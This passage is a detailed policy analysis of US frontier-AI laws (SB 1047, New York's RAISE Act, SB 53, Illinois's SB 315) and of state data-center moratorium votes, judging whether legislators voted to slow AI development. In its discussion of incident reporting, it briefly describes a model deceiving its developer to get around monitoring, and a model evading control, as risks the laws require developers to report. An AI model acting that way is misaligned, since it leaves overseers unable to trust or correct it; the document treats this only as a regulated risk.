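Only the Attorney General could sue over breaches of the safety duties, though employees who suffered retaliation for raising concerns could seek a court order. The Attorney General could ask for damages, an injunction or a fine. The largest fines applied to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $139 million run, the maximum fines would be about $14 million and $42 million.

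A company that trained without a protocol and endangered nobody would have escaped those fines, but not an injunction. The injunction is the more important remedy for slowing development, because a large developer can pay $14 million and continue, but would be in contempt if it continued after a court ordered it to stop.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate gave final approval by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The summary at the head of the bill plainly stated the ban on risky use and release, so members had fair notice of it. Across the two recorded votes, 78 legislators supported a bill that could have kept a finished model off the market.

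Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he mainly objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards even to "the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules that followed the evidence on how AI capabilities were developing and that could change with them.

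Some of this criticism is fair, because the duties applied to a covered model however it was used. One that only summarised emails would have needed the same kind of protocol as one that ran a chemistry laboratory. The complaint about adaptability is weaker, since the agency would have revised the compute threshold every year.

Newsom did not object to the shutdown capability or to the principle of a ban on release. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. Taken at face value, his message leaves open whether he would have signed a similar ban covering different models. The message also contains economic worries. He opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation.

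Overriding the governor's veto would have required two-thirds of all members in each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The August votes met that standard in the Senate but fell six short in the Assembly, where 16 members did not vote. Legislators appear not to have attempted an override. The last entry on FastDemocracy's tracker for the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, dated the day of the veto, lists consideration of the veto as pending. The lack of an attempt is weak evidence about what legislators wanted, because they had finished their regular business for the year and California's legislature had not overridden any governor for more than forty years.

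On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading figures in the field to help the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law.

### Would SB 1047 have slowed development?

California Chamber of Commerce president Jennifer Barrera said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and put the state's position as a global hub at tremendous risk (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

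These claims are hard to reconcile for any one company. For a developer already keeping its commitments, the law would have added an annual audit, some reporting and legal fees, which are small next to a training run costing more than $100 million. It would have slowed a developer that was not keeping them, as the sponsors presumably intended. Wiener's defence therefore implies that the law would hardly have slowed a conscientious developer. That is a good answer to Barrera, but it makes SB 1047 a poor example of a vote for slower AI.

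The critics have a better argument about the bill's wording. The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable risk," so a cautious company might have held a model back for months rather than guess what the Attorney General would consider unreasonable. Courts have decades of cases to guide them when they apply similar standards to other dangerous products, but they had none here. This uncertainty would mainly have delayed releases. It would have delayed training only if the company waited to earn some money from one model before training the next.

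The two sides also disagreed about when to act. Newsom wanted to wait for better evidence. Wiener answered that kind of argument in a comment to TechCrunch, reprinted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, saying that people tend to let new technologies do damage and only then regret it, and that this time they should act first. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. An analysis of SB 53 for a California State Assembly committee later acknowledged that waiting was risky because a sudden leap in capabilities could leave no time to reduce the danger. After the veto, one of the bill's co-sponsors complained in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's most promising chance at "responsible guardrails".

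### The RAISE Act as New York passed it

New York's legislature voted for a narrower ban nine months after the California veto. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Senate passed it on 12 June 2025 by a "near-unanimous vote", according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, and the Assembly passed the same text.

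As approved by both chambers, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, through either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It also required developers to put safeguards against that risk in place before deployment.

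The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. BillTrack50 summarises the two thresholds as alternatives, but the bill's text requires both. The bill also covered smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output (distillation), if their compute cost more than $5 million.

The bill could not have stopped a training run directly. Its definition of "deploy" excluded training, development and evaluation, and its safety duties applied before deployment. The Attorney General could seek an injunction, but only against a release or a forbidden use. At most, a company might have decided not to spend $139 million on a model it expected the law to keep off the market.

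An earlier draft, dated 3 June and published by the New York State Senate, came closer. It would have required a company about to train its first frontier model to write a safety protocol and send the state a copy before training. A company that had not done so would have had to wait, though the protocol could leave out the testing procedures and no official had to approve it. The draft also required annual audits, and its definition of critical harm included harm caused by a developer's "creation" of a model.

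According to the bill history at Open States, the sponsors removed all three provisions on 9 June, three days before the Senate vote. They may have done so to secure votes or to improve the governor's opinion of the bill. The near-unanimous vote was for a text that did not restrict training.

It is also unclear how many members saw the bill as a ban. Gounardes's press release on its passage, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists safety plans, incident reports and civil penalties but does not mention the ban on deployment. Gounardes compared the bill to a requirement for seatbelts and airbags, and he promised in the release that it would provide safety "without stifling innovation". A member who relied on that description could have voted for the RAISE Act as a transparency rule.

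Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the stronger provision gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. That overstates the power somewhat, because the Attorney General could only have sued, and a judge would have decided the case. But companies often change their plans to avoid being sued, so the Attorney General's reading of "unreasonable risk" would have influenced them long before any trial.

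### How the governor's deal removed the ban

New York governors often change a bill after the legislature has passed it. The governor's office tells legislative leaders what changes it wants, and if they agree, the governor signs the original bill and the leaders introduce a second one to make the changes. If they don't agree, the governor usually vetoes the bill (New York Law Journal, 2025). The second bill is called a chapter amendment, because New York publishes each new law as a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The legislature doesn't have to pass it, but MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that no legislature has yet broken such a deal, and that Governor Kathy Hochul has changed about one in seven bills this way.

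The RAISE Act reached Hochul on 9 December 2025, almost six months after it passed. Two days later, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her proposal crossed out the original text and replaced it with a near copy of California's SB 53. According to City & State New York (2025), negotiations stalled at first because the governor treated her proposal as a best offer and legislators would not weaken the bill that much. Legislative leaders then won some stronger terms, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she described the agreed changes and wrote, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill."

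The chapter amendment, S 8828, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repeals the whole of the article that both chambers had passed and puts a new one in its place. The main losses were these:

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Settled with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Safeguards against that risk | Required before deployment | Developer follows its own published framework |
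| Injunctions | Attorney General may seek them | Removed |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Companies under the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute cost | No separate coverage |
| Records that let outsiders repeat the safety tests | Required | Removed |
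| Theft of a model's parameters | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury |

The loss of injunctions matters almost as much as the loss of the ban. The June text would have let the Attorney General ask a judge to block a release, but the settled text only allows a suit for a penalty after a violation. A $3 million penalty is about 2% of the cost of the $139 million training run. The change in coverage would also exempt a new company that had raised a lot of money and trained a frontier model but had not yet earned much revenue.

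The deal added some duties, including regular reports on the risks of using models inside the company. Its only new condition on developing a model is that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

New York's legislators voted first for a deployment ban and then, within a year, for a bill that repealed it, S 8828. The second vote is weak evidence that they had changed their minds. Members who still wanted the ban could not vote on it separately from the rest of the bill, and voting against the bill meant breaking a deal with the governor, who could retaliate against other bills.

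Hochul signed S 8828 on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. If those dates are right, New York's ban on deploying dangerous frontier models was formally in force for about eight days.

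## What do the enacted frontier AI laws require, and do they leave training free?

By November 2026, three states had enacted laws on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (passed without its deployment ban) and Illinois's SB 315. California had also enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover the auditors who might examine those developers. None of the five laws forbids a training run, caps its size or requires an official to approve it first. The New York and Illinois acts do impose a small condition on development. SB 813 expressly states that it does not impose one particular condition on development. All three frontier acts can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety plan, which could include promises about training.

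Illinois was the third state to enact a comprehensive frontier AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). There is no sign of a fourth. Further duties are most likely to be found in Connecticut, where the governor signed a bill on "broad AI concerns", according to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) |
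|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Main duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits a year later | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | None | None |
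| Revenue threshold for full duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None | None |
| Developer must publish | Safety framework; report with each new model | Safety framework; report with each new model | Both of these, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None | None |
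| Audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, by an independent auditor | Voluntary | Auditors must register |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes | None | Yes, against registered auditors |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement | Verifier loses its designation | Auditor leaves the register and may face referral for enforcement |
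| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Final votes | Assembly, 59 in favour; Senate, 29–8 | Both chambers passed the amendment | Senate, 52–5; House, 110–0 | Assembly, 67–6; Senate, 39–0 | Both chambers passed it |

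### Which developers the frontier acts cover

The three frontier acts share most of their wording. California's act, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. Fine-tuning and other later modifications count towards the total, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold after 2 × 10^25 operations of further training.

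A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Read literally, however, a half-trained model that has used only 5 × 10^25 operations is not yet a frontier model. A developer could therefore argue that most of its duties had not yet begun, and the acts do not settle whether that is correct.

The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a big corporation is therefore a large developer. The Daily Herald describes SB 315 as covering models that generate that much, but the threshold applies to the company's revenue.

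Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clauses for these duties name only large developers. A start-up that trained a model with 10^27 operations and concealed an incident would break the law in all three states but would not face the fines in the table.

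### What a developer must publish and report

Each act centers on a frontier AI framework, a plan for managing catastrophic risk that the developer must publish. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. Developers choose how to handle each subject. One may set a strict test for dangerous capabilities and another a lax one, and both comply if they publish their test and follow it. New York's act requires slightly more than the others because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

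"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its use and release, so all three acts cover risks from training, although none of them limits training.

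A developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model, but nothing is due before training starts. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.

Incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could happen late in training. In California the developer would then have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, but it would not have to stop the run, and the act does not empower the office to order a stop.

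Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. These summaries are the closest the acts come to reporting on models before release. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the state, but New York and Illinois must agree to the new schedule. The states keep the summaries confidential.

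California and Illinois protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents when they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. A safety researcher clearly qualifies. An engineer who keeps the training cluster running might not, though the general whistleblower laws of both states still apply. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. New York's final act has no such whistleblower protection and requires no audit, as MultiState points out in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

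Under California's whistleblower protection, if an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also grant the employee an injunction while the case continues. SB 53 has no equivalent provision for stopping a dangerous model.

### The filing that New York and Illinois require before development

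New York and Illinois attach one condition to development. Under the amendment that the New York State Senate published, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains nearly the same sentence.

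That sentence bars development by any company that has not filed a statement. The statement mostly identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The state can prescribe the form and ask for more information, but neither act lists grounds for refusing a statement or requires anyone to approve it, so filing is not like obtaining a license. A developer could start training the day after it filed a complete form and paid.

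The penalty for ignoring the requirement is also small. The regulator can charge $1,000 for each day without a filing, after notice and a hearing. A company that completed a 29-day run costing about $139 million without filing would owe $29,000, plus any fees due. It could avoid even that by training in another state and filing only before it offered the model to New Yorkers, since the requirement applies to development only if some of it happens in New York.

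New York's regulator may write further rules, and the act mentions additional reporting and publication requirements. A rule requiring a safety plan with each disclosure statement might be lawful, but a cap on training compute would almost certainly go beyond what the legislature authorised.

### What happens after a bad audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

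The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks, model reports and related disclosures, not whether a model is safe. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully.

If the auditor instead finds that a company released a model without running the tests its framework required, the report must describe the deviation, explain the company's reasons and recommend any improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

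After the audit, the act does not suspend the model, require the company to follow the recommendations or stop it from training a successor. It penalises a company for failing to have an audit, but not for a bad result. The deviation itself is still a violation, and the report would give the Attorney General good evidence for a suit. A published finding might also worry customers and insurers, who could put more pressure on the company than a fine of $1 million.

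California's two audit laws go less far. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces an act that requires the Government Operations Agency to develop, by 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The site's summary still describes a new state commission with wider duties, but the enacted text does not create one.

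Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but SB 813 gives them a modest reason to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or performs a covered AI audit must join a state register and meet standards of independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, but removal does not affect any model the auditor examined. The register will open a year after Illinois's audit duty begins, so the first compulsory audits will take place without it.

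### Training in breach of a published plan

All three frontier acts require a large developer to "comply with" its framework and penalise it for failing to. A voluntary promise, including one about training, therefore becomes a legal duty when the company puts it in its framework.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to halt a training run if the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and to resume only when new security controls are in place. If tests show that the model gives such help and the company continues the run anyway, the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. If the company had also announced that it was following its framework, that statement could be a second violation. The company's best defence might be the point about half-trained models, if the run had not yet passed 10^26 operations at the time of the tests.

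A developer can be penalised for training a model in breach of its own framework. This is the strongest constraint on training in any enacted US frontier law, but it is weak, mainly because the developer decides what to promise. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer reviews risks when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, but none of the ten is the decision to start or continue a training run. A developer can leave training out of its framework, or promise only to "consider" a pause.

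A company can also change its framework without anyone's consent, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore drop its promise, start a 29-day training run and finish before the new framework was due. The Attorney General might argue that the published version remains binding until the company replaces it, which seems the better reading of a law meant to create transparency. Even then, the company could publish the new version and start the run the same day.

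Enforceability may even discourage companies from making specific promises, because a lawyer who knows that each clear commitment could lead to a penalty will probably advise making fewer. But a company that deleted a well-known commitment would have to explain why in public, and rivals, journalists and its own staff would notice. It is too early to know which effect is larger.

The state would also have to find out about the breach. A developer that continues a training run against its own rules does not have to report it as an incident if nobody gets hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. In Illinois, an auditor might discover the breach some months later. In California, the state would most likely learn of it from an employee. New York has neither the audit nor the whistleblower protection, so its Attorney General would depend mostly on what emerged elsewhere.

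The acts' penalty clauses provide for fines but not for court orders to stop. Other state laws might allow such orders. A long-standing New York statute lets the Attorney General ask a court to end persistent illegality in business, and California has a broad law against unlawful business practices. The RAISE Act expressly preserves existing remedies. An Attorney General could argue that a company that keeps violating its framework is doing business illegally, and ask a judge to make it comply. A developer would answer that legislators chose a specific penalty and meant it to be the only one. In New York, it could add that legislators removed a power to seek injunctions from the earlier text. The developer's argument has some merit, but the outcome is uncertain.

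### Who supported the laws

The California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of SB 53. Economic Security California Action had also co-sponsored SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed.

The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 Assembly members in favour. The bill was milder than SB 1047 and received 11 more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had a year earlier, but one fewer in the Senate.

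On 11 March 2026 the second chamber of New York's legislature approved the amendment agreed with Governor Hochul, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Support was broadest in Illinois. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, and the Republican leaders of both chambers signed on as sponsors. All five senators who voted against the bill were Republicans, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

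OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, SB 315. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told the Daily Herald that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models grow more powerful. Large developers would have preferred a federal law to differing state ones, but Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the company was open to a coordinated approach led by the states, Capitol News Illinois reports. SB 315 fit that approach because it largely copied the existing acts. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard.

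The companies were already doing much of this, which makes their support less surprising. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", and it wanted to make their reporting consistent and compulsory. The two companies also supported Illinois's audit requirement, which is a larger addition to existing practice.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The philanthropic group Omidyar Network (2026) wrote in support of SB 813 and AB 1405. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the final Senate vote as 39–0 in its list of roll calls and 37–0 in its history of the bill, a difference that may have arisen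 because two senators added their names afterwards.

### Do the laws explicitly avoid constraining development?

Of these laws, only SB 813 has text that explicitly avoids constraining development, and it does so only in part. Its closing section provides that the law does not require any developer to undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system in California. This provision is limited to audits and is not a general commitment by the state to leave development alone.

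SB 53 has no comparable clause, and it neither imposes nor disclaims a limit on training. The nearest thing to a disclaimer is a finding that legislation should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which does not cover companies at the frontier. Another finding points the other way, stating that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment" of frontier models. AB 1405, which concerns auditors, does not address limits on training either.

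The RAISE Act and SB 315 also do not mention pauses or caps, but they do place a condition on development. Both expressly forbid a large developer to develop a frontier model without a disclosure statement, although this requirement is trivial to meet.

The idea that the laws deliberately spare development comes mostly from politicians' statements. In an announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Newsom presented SB 53 as balancing the protection of communities with letting the AI industry thrive. He also called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, spoke of "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", as quoted in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). In New York, Senator Gounardes promised not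 to stifle innovation, but he was referring to the earlier text, which still included the deployment ban.

Two other sponsors praised AI's benefits in their statements without promising that development would continue at its present speed. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, spoke of putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, warned that AI without effective guardrails "poses significant risks" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

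SB 53 has no clause protecting development from any restriction, and that absence could matter in court. A developer that broke its own promise to pause could have argued that such a clause protected it from a penalty. As the act stands, the Attorney General can rely on the developer's plain duty to comply with its framework and on the act's instruction that courts interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

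SB 53 and SB 315 explicitly restrict local governments in ways that affect training limits. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 315 gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models. If San Francisco or Chicago voted to forbid training runs above 10^26 operations within the city because of catastrophic risk, the ordinance would almost certainly be void.

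## Do votes on data centers and chips count as votes to slow AI?

The Maine and New York legislatures voted in 2026 to pause construction of large data centers, which house the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Either pause could have reduced the computing power available for training, but only after a delay, and only if developers could not build elsewhere. Supporters mostly talked about electricity bills, water and noise, so the votes are weak evidence that legislators wanted slower AI. Congress, by contrast, passed a law to speed up construction of power plants and transmission lines.

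### From a building site to a training run

An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, and its share of the servers, networking and cooling roughly doubles that. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the cluster of 100,000 chips that reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days would need about 140 megawatts. The table applies the same assumptions to four sizes of data center that came up in the state debates, assuming each site is used only to train a single model.

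| Data center | Power | Chips | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that the Maine and New York bills would block | 20 MW | 14,000 | 20 days | 203 days |
| Smallest covered by the New York governor's order | 50 MW | 36,000 | 8 days | 81 days |
| Planned for Jay, Maine | 82 MW | 59,000 | 5 days | 49 days |
| Planned for Genesee County, New York | 500 MW | 357,000 | 19 hours | 8 days |

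A site just under 20 megawatts could reach the training limit in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in about three weeks. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so a fixed limit on power allows more training every year.

A halt on new data centers would leave existing ones running, so it is not a moratorium on training. It would start to constrain a developer when that developer needed more chips than its existing sites could power. Large data centers often take a year or two to build, so the shortage would appear about that long after the halt began. Even then, the developer could move chips from serving customers to training.

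The developer could also build somewhere else, since its engineers do not need to be near the chips. Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company and predicts that data centers "will just move to the states with more favorable regulations". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who opposes moratoriums, worried that data centers would move abroad.

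Neither of them offered an estimate, and moving may be harder than they suggest. A large site needs a grid connection, and WBUR (2026) reports that analysts have warned of possible blackouts on the mid-Atlantic grid. If developers are already short of good sites everywhere, losing some of them slows construction overall. One state's pause would probably still have a small effect on frontier training, but a national halt could have a large one.

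### The federal bill that calls a construction halt a pause on AI

Sen. Bernie Sanders's AI Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, would impose a national halt. His office announced it in March 2026 as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" and said it would slow development so that democracy could catch up. The bill's findings quote the 2023 open letter's call for a moratorium on training and cite statements by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that they would support slowing down if others did too.

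The bill defines an AI data center in two ways. A site of any size qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. A site also qualifies if its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it has equipment for dense computing, meaning liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts for a single server rack.

Nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site. This is stricter than the state bills because it would stop half-finished projects and might stop a developer from replacing old chips. It would not stop training on chips already installed.

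The halt has no end date, and no official could lift it. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities affected can reject them.

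None of these conditions limits training. Once Congress had met them, developers would need approval to release a product but could build and train as much as local communities and the other rules allowed. Some of the conditions would be very hard to meet, such as ensuring that no new data center worsens the threat of climate change. The halt could therefore last many years unless a later Congress repealed it.

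The export clause deals with the possibility that developers would move abroad. The commerce secretary would have to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so the clause would ban exports of American AI hardware to nearly every country.

A vote for S. 4214 would be fairly good evidence of support for slowing AI, because its sponsors and its text both give that as the purpose, though some members might vote for it because of electricity prices. There is no record of a vote on the bill.

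### What Maine and New York voted for

| State and bill | Halt | Votes on passage | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | Permits for data centers of 20 MW or more, until 1 November 2027 | House 79–62, Senate 21–13 (14 April 2026) | Governor vetoed it; House vote to override failed, 72–65 |
| New York, A11560/S10642 | State environmental permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more, for one year | Senate 44–16, Assembly 102–39 (4 June 2026) | Governor issued a narrower order in July and had until the end of the year to act on the bill |
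| Vermont, H.727 | Accounts differ on whether it contained one | Both chambers passed it | Governor vetoed it; override failed |

The Maine tallies come from LegiScan's *ME LD307* (2026), and the New York tallies come from ION Analytics (2026). ION Analytics also groups Vermont's bill with the moratoriums, but Robinson's *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers* (2026) calls it a set of regulations, and James's *Scott's data center veto was a mistake* (2026) defends it as protection for people who pay electricity bills. It is therefore safer not to count votes for the Vermont bill as votes for a halt.

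At least 14 states considered some kind of moratorium in 2026, according to ION Analytics and the Rockefeller Institute (2026). Most of these proposals apparently did not advance, and some would not have halted construction. For example, The Star's *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) lists a Michigan resolution calling for a pause on state incentives. WBUR reported in mid-April that no chamber outside Maine had passed a moratorium bill, but another chamber may still have voted on one and rejected it.

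Maine's bill began in January 2025, and legislators added the moratorium after the bill's public hearing. As amended, it would have barred state agencies and towns from accepting or approving applications for large data centers, according to the Maine House Democrats. It would also have created a council to study where data centers should go. Both chambers held several recorded votes on the bill, and the House majority ranged from 17 to 20 votes. LegiScan records that the House rejected an amendment by 115 votes to 29, but it identifies the amendment only by number.

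Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. In her veto message, she called a moratorium "appropriate" given the effects of large data centers on the environment and electricity rates in other states (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). She wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in Jay, which was expected to bring at least 100 permanent jobs.

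NEPM's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026) reports that the Jay project, which the exemption would have covered, was to use 82 megawatts. If filled with H100s and used only for training, it could have performed 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. Mills was thus willing to pause data centers in general while allowing one that could train a frontier model, which makes sense if the concern is electricity and water but not if it is AI.

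The House vote to override the governor's veto fell 20 votes short of the required two-thirds of members voting. The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, had pointed out beforehand that earlier votes had also fallen short of that level. The 72 members who voted to override were choosing between a moratorium and none, so theirs is the clearest vote in the Maine record, although it was still a vote about data centers.

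New York's halt was narrower than press accounts sometimes suggest. National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* explains that it would stop only one state department from issuing permits, and would not cover projects already under construction, permit renewals, or approvals from other bodies. Much of the bill sets permanent rules for data centers that do go ahead, including separate electricity rates. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) adds that these data centers would have to use 90% renewable energy by 2040.

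Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order of 14 July imposes a moratorium of up to a year on data centers above 50 megawatts. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that it would probably affect the 500-megawatt project in Genesee County. The order shows what the governor was willing to do, but it is not a legislative vote. Some accounts, including Higgins's, call the order a bill, which could lead readers to think New York's moratorium had been enacted.

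### Why legislators supported a pause

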